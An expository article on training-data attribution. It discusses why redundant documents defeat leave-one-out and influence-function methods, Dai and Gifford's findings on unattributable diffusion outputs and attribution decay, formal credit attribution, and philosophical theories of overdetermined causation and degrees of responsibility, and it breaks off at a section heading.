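# Redundant Training Data and the Question of Which Document an Idea Came From

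## What it means to ask which training document an idea came from

Training-data attribution is the study of which training data a machine-learning model's output depends on, and how much. Most of its methods examine one item of training data at a time. These methods have difficulty when a language model expresses an idea that thousands of its training documents contain in different words, which happens constantly. If the developers had left out any one of those documents, the model would very probably still express the idea. It is therefore unclear what it means to say that the idea came from one of them, or from all of them together. The difficulty is partly about how models behave and partly about what "came from" means.

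A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers start with random parameters and run documents through the model in small batches. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a number called the loss measures how badly it predicted the token that actually follows. An optimisation procedure then shifts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on that batch. This process repeats a great many times. The finished model consists of its parameters and contains no record of which documents changed each one. Thousands of documents have changed the same parameters, with each batch adjusting the values left by the previous one.

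Attribution is an attempt to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data after training. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into three choices: which behaviour to explain, which units of training data to credit, and how to measure the data's influence on that behaviour. The unit can be as small as a token or as large as a domain of text, though most studies credit single training examples.

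### Ideas and wordings

Even a researcher who can search the training data for a sentence may be misled by the result. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, because near-copies or shorter fragments remained, or because the passage followed a pattern, such as counting, that a model can continue without having been trained on that passage. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

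A wide enough filter can nearly settle which documents a piece of wording came from, but no filter of this type works for ideas, since two statements of the same idea may share hardly any words. Attribution methods also lean towards wording. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the fact that the calculation usually targets a single output string, which favours training examples that resemble it on the surface. They replace the string with a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. In their tests on models fine-tuned to behave badly, filtering out the examples that scored highest on this measure reduced the bad behaviour more than filtering by standard influence scores did. These results concern broad dispositions, and a single factual claim may not have a corresponding direction.

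### Copies, rewordings and implications

Training data is redundant when several documents can each supply the same idea. These documents may be exact copies, rewordings, or texts that only imply the idea, perhaps only in combination with others. For example, two websites may carry the same news article saying that heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. A textbook and a patient leaflet may each contain the idea in different words. A hospital's annual report may imply it by showing that resistant infections fell after doctors cut prescriptions, without stating the conclusion.

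Exact copies are very common in raw data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI released along with their training data. The team's web collection held 38.7 billion documents after basic filtering. Deleting exact copies cut it by 67%, to 12.8 billion, and a search for near-identical pages removed a further 23%. The team then deliberately repeated the best-rated web text, using it up to seven times. The final training mix drew on 3.87 billion documents.

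Deduplication of this sort compares text, so it does not remove most rewordings. A group at Imperial College London measured how much altered copies of a passage help a model to memorise it. Ntumba (2026) reports in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* that copies with 10% of their text changed kept 60 to 80% of the effect of exact copies, and that passages with 1,000 exact copies in real training data also had more than 20,000 altered ones. The study, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, describes the effect as syntactic rather than semantic, meaning that it depends more on shared tokens than on shared meaning. These figures therefore cover only overlapping text, and the documents that share an idea must be more numerous.

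One response is to treat near-copies as a single item. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) does this for wording by counting a passage as part of the training data if the data contains a near-verbatim variant of it. This rule makes sense for strings, but applied to ideas it would treat much of the medical literature on antibiotics as one document.

Documents that only imply an idea are even harder to find, because a list of texts that state the idea will not include them. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of an image generator that produces pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob even though it was trained only on openly licensed images, none of which show him. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) addresses a related problem in grammar and scores training sentences by how much they support a model's grammatical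 preferences.

### Leaving documents out

Write D for the full training set and v(S) for the model's tendency to express the idea when its developers train it on a set of documents S. One way to measure v(S) is to train a model on S, give it a fixed list of questions, and count the share of answers that express the idea in any wording. Two quantities follow:

- The leave-one-out effect of document i is v(D) − v(D without i).
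- The group effect of a set of documents G is v(D) − v(D without G).

The leave-one-out effect is the group effect for a group with one member, but choosing between them changes the researcher's question. *GUDA* (2026), a method for image generators, concerns the group question of how a picture would change if an entire artistic style had been absent from training. Both effects measure necessity. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) explains that most influence methods look for training points whose removal would hurt even with many other points still in place, rather than for a set of points that would be enough without the rest.

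Training involves chance, in the initial parameters and the order of the data, and this randomness can outweigh the effect of a single document. Karthikeyan and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, computed leave-one-out effects for small classifiers of handwritten characters, then recomputed them from different random starting points. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.04 for digits and 0.008 for letters. So v(S) has to mean an average over many training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) recovered leave-one-out effects for a small network by averaging over a very large number of runs.

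Nobody can retrain a large model once per document, let alone many times. Influence functions estimate the leave-one-out effect from the gradients of a single trained model. Let θ be the parameters of that model, f(θ) its tendency to express the idea, ℓ(z, θ) its loss on document z, and n the number of training documents. Then, following the derivation that Deng and colleagues give,

v(D) − v(D without z) ≈ −(1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ)

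The factors are easiest to read from the right.

- ∇ℓ(z, θ) is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the loss on document z fastest, and the minus sign at the front turns it into the direction in which training on z pushes.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes how sharply the average training loss curves, and it makes the push count for more where the training data constrain the parameters loosely and for less where they constrain them tightly.
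- ∇f(θ)ᵀ converts the resulting shift in the parameters into a change in the tendency to express the idea.
- 1/n is the weight of one document in the average loss.

Redundancy can lower the score this formula gives a document. If a thousand documents state an idea, the model probably predicts each of them well, so ∇ℓ is small and so is the score. Deng and colleagues list this penalty on well-predicted examples among the method's known problems. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, and neither is true of a language model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* therefore treats its scores as the model's response to giving a sentence slightly more weight, not as a direct forecast of retraining without it.

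### A thousand documents with one idea

Suppose that 1,000 documents in D state some idea, that nothing else in D bears on it, and that the documents are interchangeable, so that only the number kept, k, matters. Version A has a sharp threshold, where the model expresses the idea exactly when k is at least 50. Version B has diminishing returns, where the probability that the model expresses the idea is 1 − exp(−k/100). Neither curve comes from a measurement.

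In version A, v is 1 with all 1,000 documents and with any 999 of them, so every leave-one-out effect is 0, and so is their sum. Yet the group effect of all 1,000 is 1. The developers could delete 950 documents without changing the behaviour, but deleting one more would end it.

In version B, v is 1 − exp(−10), or about 0.9999546, with all the documents and 1 − exp(−9.99), or about 0.9999541, with one missing. Each leave-one-out effect is therefore about 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, and all 1,000 add up to about 0.0005. Removing all the documents together lowers the probability from 0.99995 to 0, a drop roughly 2,200 times as large as that sum.

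The reason is that a leave-one-out effect always measures a document with the other 999 in place. Deleting the documents one after another moves the model down the curve, and each deletion costs more than the one before:

| Documents still in place (k) | Probability of expressing the idea | Cost of deleting one more |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99995 | 0.00000046 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.000068 |
| 100 | 0.632 | 0.0037 |
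| 1 | 0.00995 | 0.00995 |

The costs along the whole path do add up to the group effect. Adding leave-one-out effects instead takes the cheapest step and counts it a thousand times, although about half of the fall happens during the last 70 deletions. Starting from an empty set produces the opposite mistake. The first document alone adds 0.00995, and a thousand times that is 9.95, which cannot be a probability. (Some other rules, the Shapley value among them, divide the total so that the shares do add up.)

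Influence functions have the same shortfall, because the standard estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that this additivity comes from the approximation, and that the effects of actual retraining need not add up this way. They add a term for the interaction between each pair of examples, and on six combinations of dataset and small model their estimates tracked actual retraining substantially better than the plain sum. When redundancy is heavy, however, a correction for pairs removes only part of the error. In version B, the corresponding second-order term raises the estimate for all 1,000 documents from 0.0005 to about 0.003, which is still hundreds of times too small.

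Small classifiers show the same pattern. In *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*, Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) construct a training set of eight points in four clusters of sizes three, two, two and one. Deleting any whole cluster makes the classifier fail on the test points that belong to it, yet leave-one-out assigns a positive value only to the point that is alone in its cluster. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains results like this by noting that deleting an example removes only what is unique to it, while what it shares with other examples remains in the rest of the data. *Under the Influence* (2026) studied phenomena in small GPT-2 models, chosen because they plausibly depend on specific training examples, and found that interactions across examples played a considerable role even there.

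### Three senses of "well defined"

Someone who doubts that an idea has a well-defined source may doubt that a source exists, that there is only one, or that the answer is stable.

An idea has no source if nothing in the training data meets the chosen definition. If a source must be a document with a leave-one-out effect above zero, the idea in version A has none, even though the model would never express it without the documents. A definition can also allow many sources. If a source is any set of documents large enough to produce the idea, then any 50 of the 1,000 documents in version A qualify, and there is no numerical reason to prefer one set of 50 to another.

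Stability fails when a small change in how someone puts the question changes the answer. In version A, each document gets a credit of 0 when credited singly, but the documents get a credit of 1 when credited as one block. In version B, every document has some effect, so the answer depends on how small an effect still counts. Lowering the cutoff from one in a million to one in ten million changes the number of documents that count as sources from none to all. Researchers would also struggle to determine by experiment whether a document's effect exceeds such a cutoff. If they scored one answer from each training run, they would need more than 400 million runs with the document and as many without it to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect.

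## The view that an output has a source only if removing the source would change it

One response to the zeros in version A is to accept them as correct. On this view, a document is the source of an output only if the output would have been different without it, so an output that stays the same whichever document is removed has no single source. Dai and Gifford (2026) defend this view for image generators in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. They call a generated image attributable to a unit of training data if leaving out that unit, all else equal, would have led to a different image, and unattributable if no unit passes this test. A unit can be one picture, every picture of one person, or every work by one artist.

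In MIT's article on the study, *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai reasons that if the output stays the same without a piece of data, then that piece did not affect it. If this holds for every piece in turn, he says, "it doesn't make much sense to attribute the output to any one of them." In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), an earlier version of the work, Dai and Gifford call each unchanged image a "certificate of non-attributability" because it shows that the generator did not need the omitted unit.

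### Omitting a unit without retraining

Applying the test directly would take one newly trained model for every unit. Dai and Gifford avoid this cost by building a generator out of parts that they can switch off. They use diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and cleaning it up over many small steps. At each step, the model predicts what the finished image looks like. Dai and Gifford train several diffusion models separately, as components of one ensemble, and average the components' predictions at every step. The procedure then runs as follows:

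1. Choose a number of components, n, and give each unit of training data its own codeword, a string of n zeros and ones. All codewords contain the same number of ones.
2. Train component j on exactly those units whose codeword has a one in position j.
3. Generate an image with all the components, and keep the prompt and the random noise.
4. To omit a unit, switch off every component that trained on it, and generate again from the same prompt and noise with the components that remain.
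5. Repeat step 4 for every other unit.

With four components and two ones per codeword, there are six codewords: 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. Omitting the unit 1100 means switching off components 1 and 2. Components 3 and 4 were never exposed to that unit, and each of the other five units has a one in position 3 or 4, so none of them disappears completely. This works for any number of components. Another unit could disappear completely only if all its ones were in positions where the omitted unit also has ones. Since both have the same number of ones, the two codewords would then be identical.

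If half the positions in each codeword are ones, n components allow roughly 2ⁿ/√n codewords. Each extra component therefore nearly doubles the number of units the ensemble can handle, so the number of components needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of units, N. Most of the ensembles that Dai and Gifford described in 2024 had 22 components, each trained on about half the data, and 22 components are enough for 705,432 units.

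### The radius shrinks as the training set grows

Write y for the original image and y₋ᵢ for the image that the ensemble generates once unit i is gone. The counterfactual radius of y is the largest distance between y and any of these alternatives:

CR(y) = maxᵢ d(y, y₋ᵢ)

Dai and Gifford measure the distance d in two main ways. The geometric distance compares two images pixel by pixel, while the semantic distance compares numerical summaries from OpenCLIP, a model that gives similar summaries to pictures with similar content. A small radius means that no single omission would have changed the image much.

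Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 pictures from seven public collections, which include handwritten digits, celebrity faces and paintings. The average radius fell as the training set grew, a pattern they call attribution decay. The fall followed an inverse power law, in which multiplying the amount of data by a given factor divides the average radius by a fixed factor. The fit was good for geometric distance (R² = 0.85) and looser for semantic distance (R² = 0.59). The decay appears even though the radius is a maximum, and a larger training set usually offers more units to omit and so more chances of finding a large change.

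The decline also appeared when the omitted unit was larger than a single picture. In six ensembles the unit was every picture of one person, and in two it was every work by one artist. The evidence on artists is the most limited because it comes from only two ensembles, one trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000 from a different collection.

One picture is a smaller share of a larger training set, which could by itself explain why the radius shrinks. Dai and Gifford tested this by dividing a collection of handwritten digits into 96 units and training on subsets of different sizes, so that each omission removed about 1% of the data. An omission took out about three digits at 256 pictures and about 85 at 8,192, yet the radius still shrank. It also shrank when training used every picture the same number of times, and in ensembles that generate images from text prompts.

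To find images with a radius of exactly zero, Dai and Gifford switched to digits whose pixels are either black or white, since continuous pixel values almost always shift a little. They deleted duplicate digits, sorted the remaining 59,984 at random into 190 groups, and trained each of 20 components on about a tenth of the data. Twenty components form 190 pairs, so each group trained a different pair, and omitting a group left the other 18 components running. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical, pixel for pixel, whichever group of about 316 training digits was omitted. This demonstrates that unattributable images exist, but they were rare. For the other 3,717 digits, omitting at least one of the groups changed at least one pixel.

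### When the closest match is not the source

People often trace a generated picture by looking for the training picture that most resembles it. Dai and Gifford tested this method by finding the closest training picture, leaving out the unit of training data that contained it, generating the picture again, and searching the full original collection for the closest match. If that match still came from the omitted unit, the resemblance could not have depended on training with that unit.

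The false attribution rate measures this. Let p₁ be the share of images whose closest match stays the same when the matched unit is removed, and p₂ the share whose closest match stays the same when a random other unit is removed. The rate is p₁/p₂. Dividing by p₂ corrects for matches that would have changed anyway. For example, if the match stayed the same for 60% of images without the matched unit and 80% without a random other unit, the rate would be 75%. The rate rose almost steadily with training set size in two series of ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on pictures of clothing.

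An ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated an image whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Leaving out Campin's works altered the image considerably. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated an image that most resembled a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, but leaving out all of Jones's works hardly changed the image.

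These results are a serious problem for anyone who treats resemblance as proof that one particular picture was necessary. But they do not independently support the removal view, because the rate counts a match as false whenever the ensemble could produce the image without the matched picture. Someone who thinks several pictures can each be a source of the same image would not accept that label.

### Redundancy as the explanation

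Dai and Gifford conjecture that attribution decays because the features that matter to a model's behaviour are spread redundantly across its training data. When data is plentiful, other pictures supply the same features as an omitted one, but when it is sparse, some features occur in only one place, and removing them changes the result. This would also explain the experiment with 96 units, since removing 85 random digits out of 8,192 leaves many similar ones.

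The paper leaves two consequences of the conjecture untested. Deduplication, which researchers generally expect to reduce memorisation, might make outputs more attributable, because fewer substitutes would remain for each picture. Decay should also occur in other kinds of model, including language models, because redundancy is a property of the data, not the architecture.

Research on language models gives a reason to expect the second consequence. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measures a text's effect on a model's predictions of that same text by comparing models trained with and without it. If the text has many near-duplicates, both groups of models have probably trained on some of them, so the difference between the groups can shrink.

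The evidence on deduplication is less clear. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared these individual effects in a large collection of web text before and after removing near-duplicates, and found that the texts with the largest effects were mostly unaffected. That is compatible with the conjecture if those texts originally had few near-duplicates. The filter also missed many near-duplicates, which were easy to find among the texts with small effects. Even thorough deduplication might do little to make ideas attributable again, because most rewordings would remain. The 14 unattributable digits also suggest this, since they came from a collection without exact copies.

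### What switching off components measures

Switching off components to omit one picture also removes some of the training on other pictures. In an ensemble of 22 components where every codeword has 11 ones, omitting one picture switches off half the components, and with them about half the training on every other picture. The new image may then differ from the original because of this lost training, even if the omitted picture had no influence. This tends to make the radius too large, so a small radius is stronger evidence of independence than it first appears.

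The size of this error probably depends on the amount of data, though. Components trained on large samples should make similar predictions, so shutting down half of them would change the average less. If so, part of the measured decline occurs because the components agree more, not because the output depends less on single pictures.

There is also an error in the other direction, because ensembles may be less attributable than the single models that most companies use. In an ordinary diffusion model, every training picture can affect all the parameters. In the ensemble, a picture affects only the components that trained on it. Averaging them with the other components dilutes any strong effect the picture would have had on an ordinary model, even before anyone switches a component off. In the test with black and white digits, each group could affect only two of the 20 components.

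Retraining avoids both problems, and Dai and Gifford tried it on sets of 256 and 1,024 digits. For each set, they trained one ordinary diffusion model on all the digits and another for each digit left out, for a total of 1,282 models. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. In 2024, they had also used a set of 384 pictures to compare retraining with switching off components. They listed the eight training pictures most similar to each generated image and the eight whose omission changed it most. The lists overlapped for 272 of 1,024 images when they switched off components and for 283 when they retrained, against about 159 expected by chance. These similar totals do not show that the two methods identify the same pictures. Neither check used more than 1,024 training pictures, so the results for larger sets depend on ensembles alone.

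The largest ensemble trained on 162,770 pictures, while commercial generators train on up to about a billion. Dai and Gifford expect the decay to continue at that scale, but add that a model can produce an attributable image no matter how much data it trains on. Earlier research found that commercial-scale generators produce near-identical copies of training pictures about once in a million images.

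The counterfactual radius depends on whether one particular picture changes, given fixed noise, but a language model can express the same idea in many wordings. Omitting training data could change every word of an answer and leave the idea intact, so ideas may survive omissions more easily than exact outputs do. Of the two distances, the semantic one is closer to what matters for ideas, but it has the looser fit. According to the MIT article, it is an open question whether the same decay occurs in large language models.

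### No single source, or no source at all

Version A is a case of overdetermination, which means there are more causes than the result needs. No single document was necessary, but it would be wrong to conclude that the idea is unrelated to the documents.

Dai and Gifford write that their results concern single units and do not rule out attribution to larger sets of training data. They argue that other researchers keep reporting successful attribution methods because those researchers usually test a method by deleting large amounts of influential data at once. Dai and Gifford also note that attribution succeeds trivially if the entire training set counts as one unit. They are interested in whether a finer division would work too, and their results suggest that it would still have to be coarser than a division by person or artist.

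Some accounts of the study go beyond this claim. The MIT article suggests that the connection between an image and its training data "has disappeared". Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* describes outputs as completely unattributable even when they look exactly like an artist's work, which is hard to reconcile with the near-copies that Dai and Gifford mention. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gives the example of a generator that might still produce something like a Picasso after its developers removed all of Picasso's work.

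Paul Melcher, who works in image licensing, objects to examples of this kind in Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*. He argues that if a generated image is recognisably a famous painting, the information must have come from the training data. Deleting the painting's file leaves behind the reproductions, crops and descriptions of it that any large collection contains. Dai accepts much the same point in Yavuz's *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026). He said that a generator trained without any of David Hockney's paintings could still produce something like *A Bigger Splash* if traces of the painting remained in the data. The article gives parodies as an example. Removing only Hockney's own files would then not be enough to test whether the image came from his work.

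The difficulty is more pressing in copyright law. To establish infringement, a claimant has to show that the other side had access to the work, and Dai and Gifford observe that unattributability seems to refute access if a company collects enough data. They also describe how to guarantee unattributable images by generating repeatedly and keeping only those with a small enough radius. Dai told Yavuz that it is "sort of ironic" that the more infringement a company commits, the less infringing its output becomes. He added that if every artist objected at once, removing all the artworks would leave no model. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that courts will need other ways to assess copying.

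A more general objection to the removal view is that a painting can stop being the source of an image when the developers add similar paintings to a small training set, although nothing about the painting itself has changed. A defender can accept this, because whether one thing was needed for another always depends on what else was there. This is consistent, but it makes "source" mean "irreplaceable contributor", which is narrower than what most people have in mind when they ask where an idea came from.

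### Giving credit by the removal test

Computer scientists have also turned the removal test into a rule for giving credit. Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024), in *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, start from the principle that a creator may leave an earlier work unacknowledged only if they could have produced the same result without knowing that work. They call the formal version counterfactual credit attribution.

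Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset S and returns both an output and a list of the works it credits. M satisfies the definition if the following holds for every dataset S and every work z in it. Either M always credits z, or the runs on S that do not credit z have nearly the same distribution of results as runs on S without z. "Nearly the same" depends on two tolerances, ε and δ. If P and Q are the two distributions, then for every event E,

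P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ,

and the same must hold with P and Q exchanged. A procedure that always credits everything passes trivially. One that never credits anything has to meet the much stricter standard of differential privacy, under which no single record may noticeably affect the result. A support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on a few training points, passes with both tolerances at zero if it credits those points, because removing any other point leaves the boundary where it was.

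Livni and colleagues apply the definition to training, so the credit list applies to the whole model rather than to any one answer. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, aim to credit the sources of individual answers. They study language models that consult a separate set of documents when they respond, and leave the crediting of training data to later work.

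Even in this easier setting, the definition is hard to apply. Cohen and Zhang prove that every token can satisfy it while the complete output, with the tokens' credits combined, does not. In their example, there is one document and the model writes two letters. With or without the document, the first letter is A with a small probability p and otherwise B. After an A, a model that has the document writes a second A half the time and credits the document, and otherwise writes B without credit. A model that lacks the document always writes B here. After a first B, both models write A, and the model with the document always credits it. Each step satisfies the definition exactly. The complete output does not, because the only one that appears without credit is AB, which a model without the document would write only with probability p.

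Cohen and Zhang also consider adding credits to an existing model from the outside, without changing its outputs or giving much more credit than necessary. When δ is zero, the number of queries this takes can grow exponentially with the length of the output. In the models used in their proof, a document affects the output only after the model has written one particular string of ℓ random bits, which happens with probability 2^−ℓ. Yet even the most sparing credit list must include the document with a fixed probability, however large ℓ is. This is because, when δ is zero, the rule compares ratios of probabilities, so a change in an extremely rare output counts as much as a change in a common one. Cohen and Zhang take this as a reason to doubt that the definition captures credit properly, though they suggest that a positive δ might help.

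A guarantee about omitting single items means little if the same content remains elsewhere in the training data. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) offers a related copyright guarantee that requires "golden" training data, meaning data screened for items that derive from the same copyrighted work. According to the paper, such screening is feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and hopeless for a dataset large enough to pre-train a foundation model.

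Suppose the dataset contains two works, a and b, and M can express a certain idea if it has either one, but not if it has neither. The formal definition given by Livni and colleagues does not allow M to credit neither work, although the principle they start from seems to, since removing just one would not remove the idea. The definition compares the credit lists as well as the outputs. With zero tolerance, M must credit b when b is the only work, because the idea would vanish without it. If M credited nobody when both were present, leaving out a would change the list from empty to b, which the definition forbids. M can credit a alone, since leaving out b then changes neither the idea nor the list. It can also credit b alone, or choose between them at random.

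This protection weakens if δ is too large. In version B, each omission changes the probability of the idea by less than 0.01, so if δ is 0.01, a procedure could express the idea without crediting anyone. Livni and colleagues follow the convention that δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of data points, which rules this out.

In version A with zero tolerance, the definition requires M to credit at least 50 of the 1,000 documents whenever it expresses the idea. If M credited fewer, omitting uncredited documents one after another would eventually leave too few to produce the idea, even though each omission was supposed to change nothing. But the definition does not determine which 50 to credit, and M would satisfy it by always naming the first 50 in alphabetical order.

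## The view that the source is a set of documents and each member is a partial cause

One could treat the whole set of documents in version A as the source, with each document as a partial cause, rather than crediting only some of them, as the definition of Livni and colleagues allows. Philosophers and lawyers developed this view long before language models existed, in response to a standard objection to the removal test. Suppose two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If either shooter had held fire, he would still have died, so on the removal test neither shot caused his death.

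The philosopher David Lewis based his account of causation on the removal test but applied it step by step, so that a chain of events links a cause to its effect and each event depends on the one before. Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, distinguishes two situations in which an effect has more causes than it needs. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and stops a backup from producing it. For example, someone turns off one machine and turns on another that produces the same result. The result would have happened anyway, but it depends on a late step inside the second machine, and that step depends on the person's action, so the chain correctly links the result to the action. In overdetermination, as with the two shooters, the causes have equal claims and the chains don't distinguish between them. Lewis holds that either both count as causes or neither does. He thought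 that common sense gives no firm answer here, and he was willing to accept the answer given by whichever theory does best on clearer cases.

The documents in version A also have equal status, though in a real model the order of training might make some of them backups.

The removal test could be rescued by describing the effect so precisely that every cause makes a difference to it, but Lewis rejects this because it produces too many causes. When a firing squad kills a man with eight bullets, he dies in a slightly different way than he would have from seven, so this exact death depends on each of the eight. But if a ninth soldier chose not to shoot, his bullet would also have changed the death slightly, so his restraint would count as a cause. For a language model, the equivalent is to explain the exact probabilities it assigns to each token. Leaving a cake recipe out of the training data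 would probably change these slightly even when the model writes about antibiotics, so the recipe would count as a source of that text.

### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

Another solution is to require only that a cause be a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect, rather than necessary for the effect itself. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned stove could also have started a fire, and it was not sufficient, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

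Every document in version A is an INUS condition of the idea. It is sufficient together with any 49 others, but neither it nor the 49 would be sufficient alone, and many other sets would also be sufficient. However, Mackie does not treat every INUS condition as a cause. He thinks that calling something a cause usually also implies that no sufficient condition without it was present. In version A, the other 999 documents contain a vast number of sufficient sets, so no document qualifies as a cause.

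Mackie allows one exception, for a factor that belongs to every sufficient condition present. His example is a cricketer whose injury makes his team lose the match in two ways, either of which would have been enough. In an all-or-nothing case like version A, a document belongs to every minimal sufficient set exactly when removing it would make the idea disappear, so Mackie's full analysis gives the same answer as the removal test.

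The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), has no such restriction. It counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions that actually occurred. Each of the two shots counts as a cause, because each is enough without the other. In one of Wright's cases, which resembles version A, seven polluters each discharge one unit, and five units are enough to do the damage. Each polluter is a cause because its unit is necessary to a set of five. Each of the 1,000 documents is a cause for the same reason. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, describe Wright's work as the most successful and influential of its time on causation in tort law.

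### Separate causes or one joint cause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causes with equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of their definition. All three apply the removal test under special circumstances, but they differ in which circumstances they allow.

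Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The original definition, from 2001, lets an investigator imagine that the arsonist did not drop the match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and by the same reasoning, so is the match. An updated version from 2005 gives the same result. The modified definition lets the investigator hold other variables only at their actual values. Removing only the lightning or only the match would not prevent the fire, so neither is a cause by itself. Together they are the cause, and each is part of it.

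All three versions can also handle preemption if the equations include enough detail. When Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, the investigator can add a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. If that variable is held at its actual value, "no", the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause. Holding variables fixed in this way doesn't make Billy's throw a cause. Version A specifies only which documents are present, so it contains no intermediate events that could favour one document over another.

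In version A, the original definition counts each document as a cause. If 950 others were missing, the remaining 50 would be just enough to produce the idea, and removing that document too would eliminate it. Under the modified definition, the causes are sets of exactly 951 documents, because that is the smallest number whose removal eliminates the idea. The full set of 1,000 is not a cause because it contains 49 more documents than necessary.

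The source could therefore be a set of 50 documents, which is enough to produce the idea, or a set of 951, which is the smallest whose removal stops it. There are about 10⁸⁵ sets of 50 and about 5 × 10⁸³ sets of 951. Any set of 951 shares at least one document with every set of 50, so removing it leaves no set of 50 intact.

Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under the original one. In version A, the two definitions pick out the same 1,000 documents and differ only on whether each is a cause or part of one. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that each is a cause. If two vandals break a window with simultaneous throws, knowing about either throw is enough to predict and explain the damage, and neither vandal could escape blame by pointing to the other. Schaffer also discusses an example from the philosopher Louis Loeb, in which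 someone recalls an acquaintance's name just as a friend whispers it. Loeb and Schaffer agree that the person still remembers the name, so the earlier memory is a cause even though the whisper would have been enough.

This argument does not transfer directly to version A, because one document, unlike one throw, is not enough to produce the effect. Nor could anyone predict the idea from knowing that the document was in the training data. The analogy is closer if the 1,000 documents are divided into 20 blocks of 50. Each block, like each vandal's throw, is enough without the others, and each document is a necessary part of its block. By Schaffer's reasoning, every block would then be a cause, and the documents in it would be joint contributors.

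### Degrees of responsibility

Calling all 1,000 documents causes does not distinguish a document that was nearly indispensable from one with hundreds of substitutes. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the result depend on that cause. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before the result depended on any one of the remaining six, so each of the 11 has a responsibility of 1/6. Each of the two shooters has a responsibility of 1/2.

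In version A, 950 other documents would have to be removed before a given document became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/951. With 10,000 documents and the same threshold of 50, it would be 1/9,951. Responsibility falls as substitutes are added but never reaches zero, whereas the leave-one-out effect is zero once there are more than 50 documents.

These numbers are not shares of a total, since they add up to about 1.05 in version A and to 6 in an election won by 6 votes to 5. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the definition "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that responsibility might instead halve with every change needed. Each document in version A would then have a responsibility of about 10⁻²⁸⁶.

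In version B, no number of documents guarantees the idea, so calling a set sufficient requires choosing a probability threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, a sufficient set needs 231 documents and each document's responsibility is 1/770. At 0.99, a sufficient set needs 461 documents and each document's responsibility is 1/540. Lewis's treatment of chance events does not avoid this problem. He counts something as a cause if the event would have been less probable by a large factor without it, but in version B, 990 documents must be omitted to cut the probability to a tenth.

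Responsibility also depends on the unit of attribution. Suppose that one publisher owns 960 of the documents in version A and another owns the remaining 40. If the units are publishers, the larger has a responsibility of 1, because removing its documents ends the idea. The smaller has none, because removing its 40 documents makes no difference, whether or not the larger publisher's documents are present. If the units are documents, each of the smaller publisher's 40 has a responsibility of 1/951, the same as every other document. Halpern describes the same effect with two voters, one controlling 8 votes and the other 3. The smaller voter is a cause of their candidate's victory only if the larger one can split the block of 8.

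### Witnesses in databases

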